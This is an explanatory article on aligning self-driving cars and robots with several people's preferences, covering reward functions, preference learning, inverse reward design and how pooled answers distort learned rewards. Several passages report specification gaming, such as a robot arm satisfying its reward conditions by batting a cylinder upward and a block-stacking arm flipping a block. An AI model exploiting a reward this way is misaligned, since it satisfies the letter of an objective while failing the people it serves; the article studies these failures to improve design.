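# Aligning autonomous vehicles and robots with the preferences of several people at once

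## What is hard about a robot that answers to several people?

Preference alignment means making a machine behave as people want it to. Most of the research has dealt with one person and one machine. But a self-driving car carries passengers, overtakes cyclists, yields to pedestrians and holds up the drivers behind it, and a household robot shares rooms with several people. These people often want different things from the machine at the same moment, and it can do only one of them. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, named autonomous vehicles among the systems that do not fit "one human, one AI".

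Cars and robots of this kind are cyber-physical systems, computer-controlled machines that sense and act in the physical world. *Cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines them as systems that join computation with physical processes, so that their behaviour depends on both. A car whose software works the brakes fits this definition, but a chatbot on a distant server does not.

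A principal is a person the machine should act for, such as the passenger in a driverless taxi. A bystander is a person the machine affects but does not serve, such as a cyclist on the same road. The word stakeholder covers both. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) wrote that a self-driving car's stakeholders include its passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, residents, and society at large. They expected the weight of each group's interests to vary between vehicles, and even between regions for the same car.

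### How engineers describe what a machine should do

Engineers usually model the machine's task as a Markov decision process, a simplified world that changes step by step. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) uses the example of a robot reaching for an object on a desk. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the robot and the object. An action is a control command. After each action, the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. At each step the robot also receives a number called a reward, which might be positive for getting closer to the object and negative for hitting an obstacle.

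A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as ten seconds of driving. A policy is a rule that determines what the machine does in each state. A reward function is a formula that gives a reward for each step of a trajectory, and the sum of these rewards is the trajectory's total score. The software searches for the policy with the highest expected total score.

Most reward functions in this field are calculated from features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory such as speed or clearance. The simplest form is a weighted sum, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each feature φ has a weight w. Suppose a designer scores a car's options for overtaking a cyclist as 4 × gap − 0.2 × delay, with the gap in metres and the delay in seconds. A wide pass with a gap of 1.8 metres and a delay of 10 seconds scores 7.2 − 2 = 5.2. A close pass with a gap of 0.9 metres and no delay scores 3.6,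 so the car passes wide. If the designer decides the gap matters less and cuts its weight from 4 to 1, the scores become −0.2 and 0.9, and the car passes close even though the features are the same.

### A car, a cyclist and a driver behind

People's interests can conflict even in a routine manoeuvre such as overtaking a cyclist. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put such a case to 18 experts on automated vehicles. A passenger has to reach an important meeting on time, and the car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a solid double yellow line forbids the car to cross into it.

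Some experts expected the car to stay behind the cyclist for legal and safety reasons. Others cited the passenger's lateness, the frustration of drivers stuck behind the car, or the stress a cyclist feels with a car close behind. Several thought the car should overtake despite the line. Only one, a specialist in the law of automated vehicles, said outright that it should stay behind. However, the interviewers mainly asked what the car would do, so experts who did not say what it should do did not necessarily favor overtaking. The interviewers also spoke only to experts, not to anyone in the role of passenger or cyclist.

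Invented ratings make the conflict easier to analyse. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist, another driver comes up behind the car, and the car has four options. Each of the three people rates every option from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

| What the car does | Passenger | Cyclist | Following driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Pass slowly and wide | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Pass at once and close | 10 | 1 | 10 |
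| Pull over | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The passenger is the car's principal, and the cyclist and the following driver are bystanders. The passenger and the following driver both prefer the close pass, which is the worst option for the cyclist. Waiting suits only the cyclist. Pulling over lets the following driver get past and frees the cyclist of the car, but leaves the passenger worse off. Switching from any of the four options to another makes at least one person worse off.

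No real car has such a table. Its sensors measure positions and speeds rather than preferences, and the cyclist and the following driver are strangers who may be in view for only a few seconds. Even if all three people gave ratings, one person's 6 might mean the same satisfaction as another's 8. The car must also choose from a continuous range of speeds and gaps, and each choice carries some chance of going wrong.

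Designers who want a table therefore have to fill it in themselves. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* for a similar scene with four trajectories: passing with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. They scored each trajectory for a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist, using their own formulas. The driver's score starts at 1 and decays exponentially once the car has followed the cyclist for longer than a set time. With their decay constant of 0.2, it falls to about 0.14 after ten more seconds. The cyclist's score falls as the car comes closer and as it lingers.

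With equal weights on the three parties, the small-gap pass ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Other weights put other options first. The equal-weight ranking is odd for a method meant to treat the cyclist fairly, and it may reflect the shape of the formulas more than what cyclists want. Checking this would require ratings from actual cyclists.

### Three separate difficulties

The first difficulty is that nobody can write down even one column of the table as a formula that holds in every situation. Knox and colleagues studied in detail ten published attempts at such a formula, all reward functions for self-driving cars. For nine of them, they could calculate scores for two simple cases: a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. Under seven of the nine, the drive that ended in a crash scored higher, because the reward for the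 first half of the trip, minus the crash penalty, was more than the score for staying parked.

Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before each function scored driving below staying parked. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −90. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as a parked car, so any car that crashes less often scores better by driving. They compared the published functions' crash limits with their rough estimate of the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 or 17 who are over the legal alcohol limit. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would score better by driving than by staying parked.

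Mild crash penalties may help in training, because software that learns by trial and error may respond to a harsh penalty by never moving. Knox and colleagues proposed starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, which keeps the training aid separate from the statement of what people want. Few designers seem to have worked so carefully. All eight research teams that described their process had adjusted the reward function by hand until the car drove acceptably. A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found no comprehensive method for validating a driving reward function, only the manual checks that Knox and colleagues had proposed.

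These were research systems, and commercial software may do better. But good driving depends on many things, and a reward function doesn't account for anything its author left out. For example, a function that rewards progress and omits comfort doesn't penalize violent acceleration. Many roboticists have therefore stopped writing reward functions by hand and instead infer them from people's choices between pairs of trajectories.

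Even if the car learned everyone's preferences perfectly, it would still have to choose between them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) distinguishes error in learning one person's preferences from disagreement across people, which would remain even if each person's preferences were fixed. More data can reduce the error, but it cannot make the cyclist and the passenger want the same thing. Fickinger and colleagues state that when people's preferences differ, no machine can match all of them perfectly.

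The car needs a social welfare function, a rule that combines several people's rewards into one score, for example by adding them or taking only the lowest. Different rules can favour different rows. Choosing a rule is a judgement about fairness, and somebody has to make it, even if only by setting a driving style, as Waymo does for its driverless taxis.

No rule can combine the preferences of several people if the machine doesn't have some of them. A carmaker can survey its customers, and a passenger can press a button to ask for a gentler ride, but nobody asks the cyclist. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied people in this position, who never agreed to be affected and whose goals the machine does not know. They trained a simulated assistant to help a single user in small grid-like worlds that also contained a bystander. Depending on the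 set-up, the assistance reduced the bystander's influence over what happened next in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds. The training did not aim at harm, but the assistant's objective left out the bystander's interests, so the assistant gave up nothing to protect them. These percentages come from toy worlds and are a poor guide to how often this happens on a street, but any objective that leaves someone out can have the same fault.

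A robot that guesses what bystanders want can guess wrong, because its assessment of a situation can differ from theirs. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives the example of an automated car that cuts in front of a slower vehicle. The manoeuvre may be objectively safe, and the car may calculate that the risk is low, while the people in the slower vehicle feel unsafe.

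### Why physical machines make all of this harder

Cars and robots can serve some people badly, as film recommendation software can, but they also take up physical space, so a machine serving one person may occupy space that another needs. Yang and colleagues mention a nurse's robotic assistant that gets in a patient's way. The people affected also change as the machine moves, so a designer cannot list them in advance and survey them.

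A robot may also have to act too quickly to consult the people affected. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) describes an automated car at an intersection where pedestrians have right of way. An ambulance on an emergency run comes up behind the car, and parked vehicles on both sides leave it no room to pull over. In every control cycle, the proposed planner finds the smallest relaxation of the conflicting driving rules that makes some manoeuvre possible, then adjusts the manoeuvre to lower the risk to each party. No cycle leaves time to consult the pedestrians or the ambulance crew, so the engineers have to decide beforehand how the car will measure each party's risk and which rules it may relax.

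Mistakes can injure people. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles (2026)* reports that vehicles passed an instrumented bicycle at an average distance of 169 centimetres. A third passed closer than 5 feet (about 152 centimetres), the legal minimum in several US jurisdictions, and the closest left 88 centimetres, probably too little to avoid a collision if either party had swerved. The cyclist's rating of 1 for a close pass therefore poorly represents both the many frightening but harmless moments and the rare catastrophe. The danger also limits how machines can learn. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that a robot that learns from its users' reactions during use may expose them to unsafe behaviour early on.

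Physical machines also can't use the easiest way to handle a disagreement, which is to give each person a different result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* lists personalising the system to each user as one option for AI developers whose users disagree. A chatbot can do this by giving two people different answers to the same question.

In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) build a separate policy for each new user from a few of that person's choices between trajectories. One of their test tasks is a simulated highway with separate rewards for speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions, so a hurried user and a cautious one can each have a car that drives the way they prefer.

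Personalisation takes a lot of work even where it is possible. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered exoskeletons, wearable frames that help people walk. For medical use, US regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, and a separate learned policy for every wearer would multiply that work. Each wearer also supplies only a little feedback, much of it inconsistent. Kim and colleagues propose sorting users into a few groups with similar preferences and training one policy for each group.

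An exoskeleton has only one wearer, though, and the simulated highway car has only one user. On the road, a policy fitted to the passenger also determines how much room the cyclist gets. If the car leaves a one-metre gap, that gap affects both the passenger, who wanted to hurry, and the cyclist, who wanted two metres.

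## How does a robot learn what one person wants when nobody can write it down?

As a graduate student at Stanford, Erdem Bıyık programmed a robot arm to grasp a cylinder and hold it in the air. He set three conditions: the hand must be closed, the cylinder must be above a certain height, and the hand must be at the same height as the cylinder. He recalled in I-Connect007's *Stanford Researchers Teach Robots What Humans Want* that the arm met all three without grasping the cylinder. It rolled the cylinder to the edge of the table, hit it upward and made a fist next to it in the air.

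DeepMind (2020) describes a similar failure with Lego. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. An engineer can close each loophole after seeing it, for example by requiring the fingers to touch the cylinder, but the next one will also be one the engineer didn't think of.

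A robot can instead infer the reward function from what a person does. Most methods start from the previous section's weighted sum, R(trajectory) = w·φ(trajectory), where w is the list of weights and φ is the list of features. The designer chooses the features, and the software finds the weights. It gives each candidate set of weights a probability and updates it with Bayes' rule after each new piece of evidence. To do this, it multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely the evidence would be if that candidate were right, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

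### Showing the robot what to do

In inverse reinforcement learning, a person gives a demonstration by driving the car or steering the arm, and the software searches for weights that give that behaviour a high score. In the version the Stanford AI Lab describes, the probability of a set of weights grows with the exponential of the score it gives the demonstrations. If a drive scores 2 points higher under one set than another, the odds shift towards the first by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

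Learning from demonstrations works well if the demonstrations are good. The Stanford researchers asked people to use a joystick to move a robot arm smoothly around an obstacle to a black pad. One user with long experience controlling robots produced a choppy movement that stopped short of the pad. The software can't distinguish clumsiness from preference, so after poor demonstrations one arm avoided the obstacle so strongly that it never tried to reach the goal.

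Skilled demonstrations can also mislead a robot about what a person wants. Bıyık points out that people want an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they do, so a car that copied its owner perfectly might drive too aggressively for that owner.

### Asking which of two is better

Judging two attempts is easier than performing one. In preference-based learning, the person watches two trajectories and picks one. The usual model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

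P(person picks A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A and B have equal rewards, the chance that the person picks A is one half. As A's reward rises further above B's, that chance approaches 1 but never reaches it. The model therefore allows for mistakes, which are most likely when the two rewards are close.

The overtaking example from the previous section shows how one answer changes the probabilities. Suppose the software considers only the two sets of weights on gap and delay from that example. The cautious set, (4, −0.2), scores the wide pass 5.2 and the close pass 3.6. The hurried set, (1, −0.2), scores them −0.2 and 0.9. By the formula, a cautious passenger would pick the wide pass with probability 0.83, and a hurried one with probability 0.25.

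The software starts with a probability of 0.5 for each candidate. After the passenger picks the wide pass, the cautious candidate's probability becomes 0.5 × 0.83 / (0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.25), or about 0.77. If the passenger then picked the wide pass again, it would rise to 0.92. If the passenger picked the close pass instead, it would fall to 0.43.

A real system considers thousands of candidates, and each answer gives at most one bit of information, so the choice of question matters. In active querying, the software picks the question whose answer is predicted to be most informative. Three possible first questions for the same passenger show how two selection rules differ.

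| Question | Chance of first option, cautious | Chance of first option, hurried | Average chance of the less likely answer | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide pass or close pass? | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.26 bits |
| Wide pass with a delay of 10 seconds or 30 seconds? | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 bits |
| Two almost identical wide passes? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | About 0 bits |

An older rule, volume removal, picks the question whose less likely answer has the highest average probability. This rules out the second question, which every passenger would answer the same way, but it selects the third, where the answer is random, with even odds, and the software learns nothing from it. A newer rule maximises mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the software knew the weights, and so picks the first question. In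 user studies, Bıyık found that people rated the newer rule's questions as easier to answer and preferred the robots that had learned from them.

Demonstrations carry more information than comparisons but are less accurate, so it makes sense to use both. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) used demonstrations to narrow down the candidate reward functions, then comparisons to choose among the rest. Fifteen people trained the joystick arm both with this method and with demonstrations alone. About 80 per cent preferred how the arm behaved after the combined training, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want*. But the participants did not find the combined method easier to use, largely because the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question. Generating questions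 in batches had made an earlier comparison-only system 15 to 50 times faster.

Comparisons are even more of a burden in a car, because the passenger has to sit through both options. Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, found that tuning more than three parameters this way took an impractical number of drives, some of them in styles the passenger would dislike. They therefore started the software with simulated comparisons that favour whichever style is closer to recorded human driving. Because passengers may not want to be driven the way people drive, the software treats the simulated comparisons as much less reliable than the passenger's own answers. In simulation, this helped the software find a good style faster and try fewer bad ones.

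### Pushing, steering and talking

A person can also correct a robot while it works, by pushing its arm or turning the steering wheel. The usual model assumes that people prefer small corrections and make larger ones only when the improvement is worth the effort. The software compares the features of the corrected trajectory with those of the robot's plan and shifts each feature's weight in the direction that feature changed.

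One correction changes several features of a robot's behaviour. A passenger who steers away from a traffic cone also moves the car off the centre of its lane, and the software may learn that the passenger likes driving off-centre. A few words from the passenger would make the reason for the correction clear. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines corrections with speech.

When the user says something like "Stay away from the cones!", a language model marks the features that the remark concerns. A second call to a language model suggests how much each marked weight should change, and how confident the software should be in the suggestion. The system then updates each weight by this formula:

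new weight = old weight + (s × Δφ + μ) / (Λ × s + 1)

Here Δφ is the change the correction made to the feature, μ is the change in weight that the language model suggests, s is the uncertainty of that suggestion, and Λ is how strongly the software keeps the weight near its old value. Λ is low for features the remark concerns and high for the others.

Suppose the correction changed both the distance to the cone and the distance from the lane centre by 1. If the cone has Λ = 1, s = 0.25 and μ = 2, its weight rises by (0.25 + 2) / 1.25 = 1.8. If the lane, which the user did not mention, has Λ = 100, s = 4 and μ = 0, its weight rises by 4 / 401, or about 0.01. With the correction alone and Λ = 1 for both, each weight would have risen by 1.

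Abi Nader and colleagues ran 600 driving simulations on four kinds of road, with a simulated user whose true weights they knew. On a road with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with corrections alone and 0.08 with the full system. They report that the full system reduced the error by over 70 per cent, though the reduction was about 56 per cent in a separate simulation with a robot arm. In these simulations, the language model's suggestions did about as well without the correction term in the formula, perhaps because the simulated remarks matched the features so closely.

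People's corrections and instructions are less neat. In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a real robot arm. Then 15 non-experts used a steering wheel and their voices to teach a simulated car. They said things like "move to the right lane", which matches no single feature, and one told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. With these participants, the full system had a lower error than either corrections or language alone, and they ranked it above both. They found it more understandable and more collaborative than corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

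These are good results for a small study, but the researchers had shown each participant the driving style to teach. The study tested whether people can convey a given style, not whether the system can find the style they would choose for themselves. The system also took roughly 3 to 6 seconds to record, transcribe and interpret a remark, and a car at 50 km/h covers 40 to 80 metres in that time. A remark about how the car is passing one cone therefore comes too late to change that pass, though it can improve the next.

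### Reading a written reward as evidence

Engineers do still write reward functions, and even a flawed one contains information about what its author wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating the written function as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer tends to write a function that leads to good behaviour in the situations the designer has in mind:

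P(written weights | true weights w) ∝ e^(β w·φ̃)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". The symbol φ̃ stands for the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows the written weights in those situations, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate w, given the written weights.

In their example, a robot should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Its designer is thinking only of grass and dirt, so the reward function they write includes nothing about lava. The robot would behave the same on grass and dirt whether the true reward ignores lava or punishes it heavily. The written function therefore gives no evidence for either possibility, and if the two started out equally probable, they stay so.

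Suppose the robot now meets lava. The short route across it scores 10 if lava doesn't matter and −90 if it does, while the route around it scores 6 in both cases. If the two cases are equally likely, the short route averages −40, so the robot goes around. A robot that took the written function literally would drive across. In small simulated worlds, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their method, combined with cautious planning, did much better than following the written function literally, even when the robot had no lava detector and only raw sensor readings.

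*Inverse Reward Design* deals with new situations but relies on the written reward function having worked in the old ones, so it would not have helped with Bıyık's arm, whose reward failed in the setting he wrote it for. The method would even have treated his three conditions as evidence that he wanted a fist next to a flying cylinder. A cautious robot may also avoid harmless things, such as a gravel path, because they are new. One remedy is to give it more evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments, then combines them into one estimate of the true reward. Designers found this easier than writing a single function for all the environments, and the robots performed better.

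### A robot that remains unsure

In an assistance game, the robot learns while it acts, whereas in all the methods above the software could learn first and then act as if its estimate were final. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes this as a game between a person and a robot who share one reward function, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The robot assigns a probability to each possible goal, updates these probabilities after each of the person's actions, and chooses its own actions to maximise the person's expected reward. As long as it is unsure of the goal, it has a reason to watch the person and accept correction. The person also has a reason to act in ways that make the goal clear.

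Finding the best strategies exactly requires planning over every belief the robot might come to hold, which generally takes too long for a robot at work. Simpler robots assume, as inverse reinforcement learning does, that the person acts as if alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how this can go wrong. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape from blocks and have stacked two. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.2.

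The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do this, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, since B's two blocks can go on in either order. The probability of A rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. B is still more likely, so the robot puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person could not have prevented this by putting a block on top instead, because that would have been even stronger evidence for B. The same happens whenever the robot starts with a probability below one third for A.

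A robot that expects the person to be communicating can do better. It reasons that someone who wanted B could have said so without penalty by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result in a single step when every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. These conditions cover a narrow class of problems. Their test was also a calculation with idealised players, whereas a real passenger who brakes may just want to slow down, not signal a preference.

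### What the learned weights leave out

In *QuickLAP*, designers chose the six driving features, as they do in most of these systems, and software can't learn a weight for a feature they left out. If the passenger picked the wide pass because a pothole might make the cyclist swerve, a car whose only features are gap and delay will infer that the passenger wants wide gaps everywhere.

The form of the reward function can also prevent it from capturing what a person wants. In one of Bıyık's studies, users taught a robot to hit a ball towards one of eight targets. A weighted sum of the features always scored highest near the corners of the area the robot could reach, so the software hardly explored the middle. A more flexible model, a Gaussian process, predicted people's choices better after the same 15 questions.

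Features that rise and fall together are a subtler problem, because different weights can then explain the same choices. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*. Their simulated car learns a passenger's weights for speed, smooth acceleration and motion sickness, which always add up to 1. The weight on collision risk is fixed, so no passenger can lower it to go faster. The car is meant to read the passenger's emotions rather than ask questions, and it counts the trip with the higher average emotion score as the preferred one.

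Mo and colleagues tested three invented passengers, each at low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness, for nine cases in all. In each case the car learned from 256 trips of up to a minute, or about four hours of driving. They then compared the learned weights with equal weights on four further trips per case. The learned weights gave a higher average emotion score in seven of the nine cases.

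One of the passengers, Bob, has an emotion score equal to his speed, minus penalties for acceleration, minus 4 times his motion sickness. The factor of 4 is the same in all three of his cases, but the learned weight on motion sickness was 0.81 when Bob was hard to make sick and 0.03 when he was easy to make sick. Someone who read these weights as Bob's values would wrongly conclude that he minds motion sickness less when he gets sick more easily.

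Mo and colleagues warn against reading the weights this way. The car's features, such as squared acceleration and the squared shortfall from top speed, differ from the quantities in Bob's score. Hard acceleration also causes sickness later, so the weight on acceleration can reflect Bob's dislike of sickness, and vice versa. The weights summarise which trips Bob preferred, in terms the planner can use. The third feature added little even for that purpose, since versions with only two features gave the highest average emotion score in eight of the nine cases.

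Another passenger, Zoey, is content until her motion sickness reaches a threshold, and then becomes miserable. No weighted sum of smooth costs can express a threshold exactly, so a hard limit on sickness would suit her better than any weight. On one of the four test trips with the version of Zoey most susceptible to motion sickness, her sickness was above the threshold for 7.75 seconds, and her average score over the four trips fell from 0.7 to −33.

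Real passengers also contradict themselves. The Bradley–Terry model treats this as chance, which is reasonable for slips and choices between similar options, but not for every contradiction. In one of Bıyık's driving studies, one user preferred hitting another car to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The software's estimates remained less certain for these two users than for the others. People also change their minds, but Mo and colleagues assume fixed preferences. If the answers came from two people with different wishes, the software could treat them as the answers of one inconsistent person.

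Even perfect data would not determine the zero point or scale of a person's rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction. The scale is undetermined because nobody knows beforehand how carefully a person answers. Weights of (4, −0.2) predict exactly the same choices as weights of (8, −0.4) from a person whose answers follow the rewards half as closely. Mo and colleagues fix the scale by making the weights add up to 1, but that is a convention, not a measurement. The data cannot distinguish a passenger who cares intensely but answers carelessly from one who cares mildly but answers carefully, which becomes a problem when their rewards are added together.

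## What goes wrong when several people's answers are treated as one person's?

A carmaker needs many comparisons to learn what passengers want, so it will usually collect them from many people and fit one reward function to all the answers. But the Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer comes from the same reward function, so it treats disagreement between people as random.

The cautious passengers from the previous section pick the wide pass with a probability of 0.83, and the hurried ones with a probability of 0.25. If half of a company's customers are of each type, 54 per cent of the pooled answers favour the wide pass. The Bradley–Terry formula gives 0.54 when the two rewards differ by ln(0.54 / 0.46), or about 0.16, so the software learns that difference. The true differences are 1.6 for cautious passengers and −1.1 for hurried ones.

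A difference of 0.16 would suit a passenger who hardly minds how the car overtakes, but this company has no such passengers. Collecting more answers would not change the result. The difference is also so small that a minor term elsewhere in the reward function would outweigh it. For example, a penalty of 0.2 for driving near the centre line would make the car pass close with everyone.

When the groups differ in size, the car follows the larger group's preference. If 80 per cent of the customers are cautious, 72 per cent of the answers favour the wide pass and the learned difference rises to 0.92. The car then passes wide for everyone, and the model treats the hurried passengers' answers as mistakes.

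*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which a single reward function was fitted to the answers of users who wanted different things. In one task, each simulated user wanted a machine to cross a maze to a goal of their favourite colour. The reward function averaged their wishes, and the machine headed for a place that none of them wanted. In simulations where one group was in the majority, the fitted reward matched that group's preferences and ignored everyone else's.

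### The ranking that pooling produces

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what pooling does in general. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the software's input, such as who is answering. They proved that a reward function fitted to such data ranks the options by their Borda count, a score best known as a voting rule:

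Borda count of A = average, over the options B, of P(a random person prefers A to B)

The proof assumes unlimited answers, equal numbers of questions about every pair, and a reward function flexible enough to give each option any score.

The result can be quite odd. Suppose 60 per cent of passengers in the overtaking example rank the four options, from best to worst, as close pass, wide pass, pulling over, waiting. The other 40 per cent rank them as wide pass, pulling over, waiting, close pass. Each cell in the table below gives the share of passengers who prefer the row's option to the column's.

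| Option | Close pass | Wide pass | Pull over | Wait | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Wide pass | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Pull over | 0.4 | 0 | – | 1 | 0.47 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.13 |

The fitted reward ranks the wide pass first, although 60 per cent of passengers prefer the close pass. If the company had asked only about those two options, the close pass would have ranked first. An engineer who chooses which trajectories to ask about therefore influences which one ranks first, probably without knowing it.

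Pooled comparisons also lose most of the information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20 per cent who need it and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it does more good than harm. But 80 per cent of the answers favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to do that.

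If the users had given numerical ratings, ordinary regression would have recovered the average of 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons. If the information were worth only 1 to the students who need it, the average would be −0.6, yet every student would answer exactly as before, so comparisons can't distinguish the two cases. Pooling does give the same ranking as the average if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every option. That seems unlikely on the road, where people will disagree more about a close pass than about a slightly later turn signal.

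A designer can at least try to find out where people disagree. Distributional preference learning gives each option a range of possible rewards instead of one number, and a wide range is a sign that people may disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on two sets of comparisons between chatbot answers, one judged for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. When the software learned from one set, differences between the answers explained 89 or 77 per cent of the variation in reward, depending on the set. When it learned from both, they explained only 53 per cent.

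Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* that a range of scores for each moment isn't enough for a robot. Suppose one group of passengers gives 1 point each to stretches A and B of a drive and none to C, while an equally large group gives 1 point to C only. Every stretch then has the same range, with half the passengers giving it 1 and half giving it 0. The software can't distinguish a drive along A and B, which gives one group 2 points and the other none, from a drive along B and C, which gives each group 1.

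### Learning several reward functions at once

The alternative is to learn a separate reward function for each taste. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) does this for a robot that puts a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so the robot might knock something off. The top shelf has some room but usually holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of room but holds toys.

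Sorting the answers by taste beforehand would be simpler, but it is often unclear where to draw the line between, say, timid and aggressive driving. Sorting them by person leaves little data for each reward function. It can also fail outright, because a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry.

Myers and colleagues instead assume that M reward functions lie behind the answers, each a weighted sum of features, and that a share α of the answers comes from each. The software shows a person K trajectories and asks for a ranking from best to worst. In the Plackett–Luce model, the person picks a favourite with probability proportional to e^reward, then picks a favourite from the rest in the same way, and so on until none are left. With two trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of a ranking is then a mixture:

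P(ranking) = α₁ × P₁(ranking) + α₂ × P₂(ranking) + …

Suppose a fast, a medium and a slow drive have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for people who like speed, and −2, 0 and 2 for people who dislike it. Someone who likes speed picks the fast drive first with probability 0.87 and then the medium one with probability 0.88, so they give the order fast, medium, slow with probability 0.76. Someone who dislikes speed gives that order with probability 0.002. If 60 per cent of the answers come from people who like speed, the model predicts this order in about 46 per cent of answers (0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.002).

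The software uses Bayes' rule to infer the weights and shares from the rankings. It chooses each new set of trajectories by the mutual-information rule from the previous section.

### Why pairs are not enough

Anonymous choices between pairs of options can't always separate two groups. Suppose half of a crowd likes speed exactly as much as the other half dislikes it. For any pair of options A and B, someone in one half is as likely to pick A as someone in the other half is to pick B, so the pooled answers split evenly. They would also split evenly if the two halves disagreed about clearance instead, or if everyone answered at random, so these crowds can't be told apart from any number of such answers. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) gives a general theorem implying that pairwise choices alone can leave even two groups indistinguishable, however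 many options there are.

Rankings help because each one records several judgements by the same person. In the example with three drives, people who like speed and people who dislike it each rank the medium drive first only 12 per cent of the time, whereas people answering at random would do so 33 per cent of the time.

The required length of the rankings depends on the number of groups. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) proved that even complete rankings can't always separate M groups if there are 2M − 1 options or fewer. They use this result to question an earlier analysis that found four voting blocs in an Irish election with five candidates, since a different set of blocs might have fitted the same votes equally well. The same doubt applies when engineers find "timid" and "aggressive" groups in passenger data.

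Myers and colleagues extended another of Zhao and colleagues' results to robots, which have far more trajectories than anyone could rank at once. Rankings of K trajectories are enough to separate M reward functions if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2) / 2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers from 1 up to the rounded number. The formula gives 2! = 2 reward functions for rankings of six trajectories and 3! = 6 for rankings of eight. The guarantee holds for all but a negligible set of special cases, and it requires unlimited rankings from people who behave as the model assumes.

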